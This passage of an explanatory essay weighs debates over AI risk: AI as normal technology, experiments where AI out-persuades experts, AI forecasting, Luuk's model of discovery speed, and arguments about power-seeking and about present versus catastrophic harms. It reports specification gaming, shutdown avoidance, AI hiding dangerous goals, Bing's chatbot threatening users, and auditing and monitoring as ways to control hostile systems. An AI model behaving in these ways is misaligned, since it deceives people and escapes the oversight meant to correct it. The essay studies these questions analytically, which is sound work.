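Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on intelligence than on *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They doubt that anyone can place different species, let alone machines, on a single scale of intelligence. Technology's effect on human power is easier to see. A brilliant person brought from the Stone Age to the present could not predict an election, because that takes polls, statistics and computers. Human ability therefore depends much more on tools than on biology. On this view, AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. AI would then have to outperform trained people with good equipment, not people working unaided.

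Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of possible performance in many tasks. In chess, there is almost no limit to how much more calculation helps, and computers now play far better than people. But many real events involve chance, which leaves an *irreducible error* that no amount of thinking can remove. Narayanan and Kapoor think human performance is near that limit in two areas that matter for AI risk. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

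AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* supports part of this argument. It cites the behaviour of the human brain as an example of something that even unlimited intelligence could not fully predict. But such a limit could be well above what people can do now.

The rest of the argument is about *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into products, organisations and daily use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Early adopters learn to use the product. Finally, organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed, and the last can take decades. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks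 of the delay are obvious.

Safety concerns also slow the development and use of AI. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let an unfinished car make mistakes on busy roads. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

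Narayanan and Kapoor think that even self-improving AI would not escape these delays, because so many of the limits lie outside the technology. An AI that rewrote its code to think ten times faster would still need permission to run a drug trial, and patients to take part in it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of these limits *should* stay outside the system. They acknowledge that their thesis is therefore partly a recommendation. A government could remove one of the limits by giving an AI control of its power grid.

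### Alexander's reply

Alexander and his colleagues argue that the difficulty of measuring intelligence doesn't make superintelligence meaningless. They cite a satirical paper that uses the same reasoning to conclude that no machine can be larger than a person, because size could mean height, weight or volume. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the objection about measurement, but it doesn't settle how much power a very intelligent machine would have over people who also have machines.

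They also see no reason to assume that the irreducible error is at the human level. They suggest that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have taken professional pundits as the limit of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters, who did better, and teams and new ways of combining predictions later improved on their results, so anyone who had declared a limit at any of these stages would have been wrong.

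They point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. They therefore treat the two decades spent on self-driving cars as evidence of how much data AI needed to learn from, which could change, and not as a fixed limit on the speed of progress.

They respond that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of diffusion, rather than cautious ones such as hospitals. In the scenario they expect, only AI companies, governments and armed forces need to adopt AI quickly. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works. Once the company has superintelligence, the AI could help overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

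If AI could reliably persuade officials, it could influence many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor place outside the system. Their prediction about persuasion is therefore more important to their argument than it first appears.

### Where they talk past each other

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point in their September 2025 guide, because they thought Alexander had mostly talked past them. He had argued that evolution on the African savannah was unlikely to have produced the best possible forecasters, but they had already rejected the idea that biology sets human ability. They explained that the irreducible error is not fixed, since better polling and training can reduce it, and AI may help with both. Their narrower claim is that the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, so vast computing power won't bring the decisive advantage it brings in chess.

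Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the savannah argument misses their point, but Alexander's history of forecasting doesn't depend on that argument. The history is mostly about better methods and tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor can say that people keep improving because their tools do, while Alexander can say that every supposed limit turned out to be temporary. It is still unclear whether the next tool will need people at all.

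The exchange also leaves unclear who counts as "human". If people may use the best AI available, AI alone can beat them only if their involvement makes its answers worse, so the prediction becomes very hard to refute. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote of *simple* automated tools, and a system that searches for evidence in several languages and debates its conclusions with other systems isn't simple in any ordinary sense. If people are limited to simple tools, the prediction could turn out to be false, which makes it more interesting.

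Alexander also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what they are arguing over. He calls self-improvement the main disagreement and is surprised that their essay says so little about it. They say little because they think obstacles outside the AI would remain even if it improved itself. So he mostly explains how AI might quickly become superintelligent, while they mostly ask what it could then do.

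### Can AI out-persuade experts?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a British policy proposal. Software then matched them at random with a human or an AI for a typed conversation, without telling them which it was. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards they rated their agreement again. As a baseline, other people chatted with an AI about something non-political.

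The human opponents came from four groups, three of them chosen for skill or experience in persuasion. Some were ordinary members of an online survey panel, and others were the best of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics by vote and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in every group except the survey panel could win up to £1,000.

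| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

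Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

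Slowing the AI down worked much better. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds. It made little difference whether the claims were true, and the people they were trying to persuade could barely tell true claims from false ones.

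The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects largely faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

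This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim as they worded it. Changing one's mind about a policy is not an action and is not usually against one's interest. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity is an action and does cost something, but the sum is tiny and many people are glad to give. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or a password would be a much better test. The humans also wrote alone and could not paste in prepared text, so a team with tools might have done better.

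But the results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Trained people with strong incentives were far from any limit on persuasion, at least in typed conversation with strangers. The AI won by writing faster and writing more, the kind of advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor expected to matter in chess but not in human affairs. A team of people could match its output only by writing much faster or by having an AI write for them.

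The results also suggest caution about Alexander's picture of AI influencing bureaucracies. An official who must approve something dangerous has time to reflect, colleagues to consult and reasons to refuse. An effect that mostly disappears within months might be enough to get the official's approval, but probably not to keep an institution's support for years. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

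### Can AI out-predict experts?

Until recently, the evidence on forecasting favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results for four consecutive quarters, from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The bots scored lower than the professionals in all four, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, and chance could plausibly explain only the smallest gap. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

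It may have happened sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its continually updated test. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth.

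These forecasting systems combine several language models, which research different parts of a question and debate the answer. They can also do in half an hour what would take a person a week. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes how an AI from the company Preseen read official results in Amharic for a question about an Ethiopian election. For another question, it followed Vatican newsletters to learn about the Pope's travel plans. The piece is by a forecaster who works with Preseen and has an interest in the technology's success, but he calls the tournaments closer to "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Someone can win a seasonal cup partly by luck, and not every strong forecaster enters.

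There are also reasons to distrust some of the more striking claims. Several research papers have reported that AI matches superforecasters on questions whose answers were already known when it was tested. Information about the outcome can leak into what the AI reads in such tests, and *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept them as proof. The Hindustan Times article mentions a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market, but so many people place such bets that a gain like this could be luck.

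For the prediction itself, the important comparison is with the best *teams*. In August 2026, Alexander made a rough scale in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, partly guessing some of the figures.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general-purpose AI model | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best specialised AI forecaster | 30 |
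| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in good conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

By these figures, AI had not yet caught up with the professionals, let alone the best team. In November, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. He cites the Metaculus Cup and the institute's test. Neither pits AI against a well-equipped team on geopolitical questions alone, so the prediction still stands, though AI is much closer to disproving it than it was a year earlier.

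Whether greater intelligence brings greater power depends on how predictable the world is. In a 2010 study, Daniel Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports results and 6% for box-office takings, which suggests that extra skill soon stops improving forecasts much. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable. Geopolitical questions are different, since it takes little insight to say that the United States is unlikely to bomb Canada next month. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans.

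But his own estimates of what that would mean are modest. He works out three possible limits on the scale, at 56, 65 and 85, by assuming that AI will improve on people by as much as some earlier advance did. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen. Forecasters at those three limits would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a single question, but it could be worth a great deal over thousands of investments or military decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say which of these counts as "meaningfully", so both sides could claim to have been right.

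Conditional forecasting, which predicts what would happen if someone took a particular action, would bring the most power. A government wants to know whether a tax cut would cause inflation, and someone plotting a coup wants to know how the army would respond. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters in November.

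Narayanan and Kapoor's posts up to May 2026 appeared before the persuasion results were published and before the September tournament. They could reply with a point already in their guide, that human forecasters will use these systems and improve along with them. Telling the Future confirms that the best forecasters already do. It also asks how much longer AI forecasters will need human supervision, and the reply won't help if they soon need none.

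### Has AI spread quickly or slowly?

The two sides disagree even about how much people use AI today. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI. People had taken it up faster than the personal computer, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Alexander's side points to a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and to another in which use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these figures are weak evidence of how, or how much, people use AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

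Broader economic data from 2026 fit slow diffusion. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cited figures collected by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. Economic growth in the United States was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed easy to automate.

One would expect AI to change software fastest, but claims about its progress there are hard to check. Google announced in May 2026 that AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noticed that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google had not released the prompt or the resulting code, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the system was new. Agents can produce a great deal of code without producing a matching amount of useful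 software.

The slow pace of AI's effects so far doesn't guarantee that later effects will be slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique published on LessWrong in 2026, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A technology could spread like electricity for fifteen years and then do something electricity never did. Alexander makes a similar point about self-improvement. He also expects it to be gradual, but warns that gradual change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

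Slow diffusion also protects people from some dangers much better than others. Kapoor and Narayanan say that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Unlike their argument about jobs, which rests on slow diffusion, their argument about misuse rests on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, so finding them convincing on jobs is not a reason to be as confident about cyberattacks. An AI acting on its own against human wishes wouldn't have to wait for adoption either, since it would not need customers.

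### How much faster could a cleverer scientist work?

Alexander and his colleagues expect superintelligence to make discoveries that give it, or whoever controls it, overwhelming power. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to calculate how much intelligence would speed such discoveries up. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, imagines a scientist who faces many hypotheses, of which only a share *r* would lead to progress. With probability *β* (beta), the scientist picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the scientist picks one at random. The chance of picking a useful one is therefore

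*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

A perfect scientist has a *β* of 1. To compare two scientists, we divide one's chance by the other's. Luuk treats a *β* of 0.1 as ordinary and 0.9 as superintelligent, which gives these results:

| Share of hypotheses that are useful | How many times faster the superintelligence is |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| Half | 1.7 |
| One in ten | 4.8 |
| One in a hundred | 8.3 |
| Almost none | approaching 9 |

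Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, but the advantage cannot exceed 0.9 divided by 0.1, or ninefold. Luuk also simulated six settings in which each discovery could make others possible, and the same two scientists differed by a factor of 1.8 to 8.9. When each test took 100 times as long, as experiments in the physical world might, even the perfect scientist needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4. Making the scientist wait for permission at some points cut the superintelligence's lead in fast, digital work from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8.

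The limit of nine comes from the numbers Luuk chose. If an ordinary scientist had a *β* of 0.01, the limit would be 90. Nobody knows how to measure *β* in a real person, so we cannot use the model to estimate how large the advantage would be. The model also assumes that intelligence affects only which hypothesis the scientist tests, not how long the test takes. But a cleverer scientist might design a quicker experiment, replace it with a simulation, or get three answers from one trial. A real superintelligence might also think of hypotheses that nobody else had listed.

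Even if the limit of nine were right, 45 years of discoveries would fit into five, so the limit is less comforting than it sounds. Luuk is arguing against a much faster scenario, in which AI goes from superintelligence to supremacy within minutes or weeks. The argument works well against that scenario wherever the AI needs slow experiments to learn something new, but badly in purely digital areas such as hacking, where tests are quick, an exception Luuk acknowledges. It doesn't apply at all if the dangerous knowledge or weapon already exists and the AI only has to get access to it. Luuk concludes that restricting what AI systems can do and know would protect people better than limiting their intelligence.

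### From having power to seeking it

A machine could be capable of taking over the world and have no inclination to do so. Many arguments for catastrophe fill this gap with instrumental convergence, counting power among the means that almost any goal would lead a system to seek. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this runs together three claims:

- **Goal realisation:** power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
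- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to seek power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful but thinks the argument for catastrophe needs much more than that. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few do so in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone wants total control of humanity. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

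The usual reply is that developers will give AI the wrong goals by accident. Researchers have found many small examples. A program that earned points for leaving no visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments.

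Thorstad replies that an AI could be slightly misaligned in harmless ways, for example by caring a little too much about green tea. Most examples of more serious errors come from very simple systems. A language model can interpret "cure cancer" as people intend it. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, whether it would infect people to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

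Thorstad is right that the simple examples don't establish the catastrophic claim. But GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence against it, because knowing the right answer in a conversation is different from acting on it during a long task. Thorstad mentions that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them, and such a system would presumably have refused too. His version of the catastrophic claim is also stronger than a pessimist needs, because if one very powerful system could disempower humanity, it wouldn't matter that a thousand others had no such goal.

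Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. In a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, power means the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and most possible goals favour keeping one's options open. Being shut down leaves an agent with few options, so it would tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish the catastrophic claim either. There is a large step from avoiding shutdown to trying to rule everyone, though a machine that resisted being switched off would already be a serious problem.

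So far these arguments show that nobody has proved AI will seek catastrophic power, but not how likely it is to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most *speculative* risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. By contrast, they say, nobody doubts that there is some risk of nuclear war. AI Futures Project objects that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Alexander and his colleagues accept that the risk from AI is harder to estimate, but they think the difference is only one of degree, and that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist.

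If some systems did seek power, people would have to rely on controlling them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest auditing AI before its release and monitoring it afterwards. They compare misuse to fraudulent email, which filters and secure browsers stop better than rules about what people may write. Alexander and his colleagues cite a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop any attacker except Israel's intelligence service, which nothing will stop. They think a hostile superintelligence would be just as hard to stop. But they agree that auditing and monitoring would be valuable while AI stays close to the human level, because these measures could control it long enough for people to find better ones.

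## Are present harms and future catastrophe separate problems?

A good argument for treating present-day harms and future catastrophe as separate problems starts with differences in their timing, victims and evidence. When a biased program rejects a woman's job application, she is harmed now, and an investigator can compare her treatment with that of similar men. If a superintelligence killed everyone, there would have been no earlier case to study.

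The remedies also differ. A court can order the employer to pay compensation and stop using the program, and the threat of such orders makes other employers more careful. Compensation is useless after extinction, so people who fear it want to stop companies from building dangerous systems. The relevant experts differ too. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, says that different groups are best placed to deal with old problems that AI makes worse, new problems that it creates, and risks from uncontrollable systems. An employment lawyer may know how companies hide discrimination but has no special insight into whether a machine would resist being switched off.

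Research reflects this division of labour. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from *AI ethics*, which mostly studies harm from systems in use, and *AI safety*, which mostly studies how to keep capable systems reliable and under control. Ways of giving affected people a say in a system's design appeared only in the ethics papers, and visions of a world after AGI only in the safety papers.

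A person who keeps the problems apart can also judge them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares find existing AI useful and, without contradiction, expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton ranks the two concerns without dismissing either. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes him as calling replacement by smarter machines the more serious threat, even though "bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

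A society can also act on two verdicts. A government could pay hospitals to use AI that reads scans while forbidding anyone to build systems above a certain level of capability. With a single verdict on "AI", it would have to either give up the better scans or accept the danger. Separate verdicts work best when the technologies are distinct. A program that only reads scans will never become a superintelligence, but a general-purpose chatbot may share much of its design with the next, more capable model, and its subscribers help to pay for that model. Someone who welcomes the chatbot but fears its successors has to say at what point they would stop welcoming new models.

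Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly study present harms and future catastrophe separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of the papers they examined did not engage seriously with the other field, and that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field.

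These figures are better evidence of researchers' habits than of whether the problems are separate. A paper on detecting faulty data counts as disengaged even if its topic gave no reason to discuss the other field. The 95.4% figure also depends on scores from a language model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement rose after they read the model's explanations and sometimes changed their own scores, which made the check less independent.

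Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that specialisation lets researchers avoid quarrels over values and follow independent lines of inquiry. But each field may also reinvent the other's ideas, and both may neglect problems that fall between them.

### Shared causes and institutions

Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms have common root causes. Both had helped draft the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it.

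One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI systems that reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of software meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending on each patient. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the software underestimated how much care they needed, although nobody had set out to discriminate. The racing-game program that chased points had a similar fault, because its designers also measured something close to what they wanted but different enough to cause problems.

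The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed the release of its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to be more efficient. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed them into poverty.

Better alignment would have helped with the health software, but probably much less with the Dutch scandal. A more accurate program would have made fewer false accusations, but officials also chose to trust the profiles and demand the money. A perfectly aligned system does what its users intend, so a harsh government could use one to ruin people more efficiently. Accountability therefore connects present harms and future catastrophe more firmly than alignment does.

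Part of Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* is that the research directions, policies and collaborations people establish now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on present problems could in turn benefit from the forecasting and contingency planning of those who work on long-term risks. A regulator that had spent ten years inspecting hiring software would have trained staff, legal powers and experience of companies that withhold information. These would help it oversee frontier models, but only partly, because it might still have no idea how to test one.

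The two fields also share some technical problems, such as tests of AI that may not measure what people think they measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an ethics paper that criticizes many benchmarks for never clearly defining what they are meant to measure. They also quote a safety paper about *probes*, tools that look inside a model for signs that it represents a statement as true. The probes might instead detect something as trivial as whether the sentence contains a negation. A government that relies on a bad test could be wrong about whether software is fair or whether a powerful system is under control.

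### Present AI as a risk factor

Existing AI might also make other disasters more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) call it a potential *risk factor*, a term they take from Ord. A risk factor may not itself destroy humanity's prospects, but it raises the chance that something else will, or makes people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

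Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several paths from existing AI to such disasters, none of which requires AGI. Countries that compete for the lead in AI may become more likely to fight, and may neglect safety as they approach more powerful systems. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, which often favours anger and falsehood. If this leads people to distrust their government, they are harder to protect in a pandemic, because quarantines and vaccination depend on cooperation. AI surveillance could help a repressive regime last indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

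Some evidence supports the early links in these chains. During its 2016 disinformation campaigns, Russia's Internet Research Agency used Facebook features to gather large groups of like-minded users. Conspiracy theories about vaccines spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. A study by Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, under democracies as well as dictatorships. The later links are much more speculative. For example, people who refused a COVID-19 vaccine might accept one for a disease that was killing a third of their neighbours.

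Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. For example, AI that helped scientists design vaccines would reduce the danger from pandemics. Their paths show how present AI *could* raise existential risk, but not whether it does so on balance.

Even a small effect of today's AI on other risks could matter to someone who assumes that AI's capabilities will stay limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI spreads distrust and so raises the chance of a pandemic causing an existential catastrophe this century from 3% to 3.3%. That increase of 0.3 percentage points is larger than the 0.12% chance that the median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting experiment gave to AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. A person with similar views could reasonably worry more about how today's AI affects other risks than about superintelligence.

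### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In the risk-factor argument, something other than AI, such as a virus, usually does the final damage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, suggests that the harms from AI could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe.

A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by the paper-clip machine. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

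Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imaginary world in 2040. The path to collapse has roughly seven steps, and some have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Step | What happens in the scenario | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | AI out-persuaded experts in typed conversations, but most of the effect faded within months |
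| Weak security | Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks | AI agents broke into several real organisations in 2026, but did not bring down a national grid |
| Surveillance | Governments of all kinds watch their citizens, who stop speaking freely | Greek politicians and Polish activists have been targets of phone spyware, and researchers found self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe |
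| Economic damage | Automation removes nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | Very little: figures cited in May 2026 put American unemployment below 5% |
| Trigger | An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents | No precedent on this scale |
| Spread | Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust gets in the way of repairs | Failures have spread through electricity grids, and COVID-19 disrupted economies worldwide |
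| Permanent collapse | Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover | None: past civilisations have collapsed, but humanity recovered |

Evidence that a step has begun also doesn't show that AI is the main cause. Governments can spy on phones without advanced AI, and people distrusted politicians long before chatbots existed. Not every step has to happen for a society to become fragile. Distrust and bad security alone might be enough, even if most people kept their jobs.

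But a collapse is existential only if it is permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains well how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world economy did recover from COVID-19.

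Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the idea, accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which doesn't require the damage to be permanent. This version is much easier to defend, because blackouts and riots that killed millions of people would be a catastrophe even if society recovered within 200 years.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is a reason to look for warning signs, and proposes computer simulations to find out how the harms combine. Until someone builds good simulations, the scenario can show that a gradual catastrophe makes sense, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh may be right that there is no inherent reason to consider a gradual catastrophe less plausible than a sudden one, but that comparison doesn't establish how likely either is.

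If AI never becomes much more capable than people, a takeover by superintelligence won't happen, but a gradual catastrophe still could. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between these two kinds of catastrophe to criticise an existing model of how humanity might survive AI. Vredenburgh argues that the model needs to allow for more ways an existential threat could arise.

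The distinction also divides existential risk into problems with different remedies. For sudden catastrophes, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI. For gradual ones, many separate bodies would each monitor one part of society and share their warnings, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. This distributed monitoring is more like the regulation of present-day harms than like central control.

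Some critics of existential-risk research see this overlap as a reason not to make extinction a priority. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue superintelligence would face many physical constraints, so researchers who work on tangible problems would have several chances to also reduce the existential risk. This seems right for gradual catastrophes, since a country with a secure power grid and trusted institutions would be harder to bring down. It is less convincing for sudden ones, because a system could pass every test for bias and still have a dangerous goal that nobody had thought to test for.

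### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to any alliance between the two camps. This account of their argument comes from Häggström, who disagrees with them. Torres invented the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a moral priority. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres explore the movements' history and connect them to older ideas such as eugenics.

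Torres argues that people who want to make AI safe and people who want to build it as fast as possible share these intellectual roots. Once the first group decided it had solved alignment, it would join the second in the race to superintelligence. Torres expects nothing good from superintelligence even if alignment works, and regards it as an inherently Western and colonial project.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, also think that an ethical critique of AI should begin with power, in their case the growing power of large technology companies. They warn that the pursuit of profit can lead people to overlook discrimination and the exploitation of workers. They propose working with the communities that AI harms and giving them more of a voice.

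Häggström accepts part of this criticism. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while racing to build more capable AI. He also recalls that until recently safety researchers hardly dared to suggest slowing AI down because they feared looking like enemies of technology. But many now call for a slowdown, which is the opposite of what companies in a race should want. He thinks the two camps are natural allies against people who play down all of AI's risks. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton's comparison of the two threats without its ending, where Hinton said people must urgently confront bias.

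Brauner and Chan reply to the related charge that the extinction statement was an industry ploy. They point out that most of the people who signed it were academics who did not work for industry. This is a fair answer about motives, but a sincere professor who warns that AI may soon overpower humanity could still help a company convince investors that its product is extraordinarily powerful.

This dispute mixes two questions. *Evaluating* a risk means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The *politics* of a risk concerns who gains when people talk about it, and whose hopes for the future they take seriously. A company that sells flood barriers profits from warnings about floods, but the river may still flood. Even if Torres is entirely right about who benefits from talk of superintelligence, superintelligence could still be deadly. Whether such talk also takes attention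 from present harms is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

The two questions are not entirely independent. Somebody has to choose which risks to study, and researchers who ask how to manage superintelligence may make its arrival seem inevitable. A critic who wants nobody to build it has reason to object to such research. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also want nobody to build it at present. They and Torres reach a similar practical conclusion from very different beliefs about the future, and would disagree about what to do only if someone found a way to make superintelligence safe.

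The critique from power also connects present harms to future catastrophe, though it seems to separate them. If a few companies can ignore the people their products harm today, they can probably ignore people who object to more dangerous products later.

### Four cases

How separate the two problems are in practice depends on whether the same remedy would help with both. Four cases give different answers.

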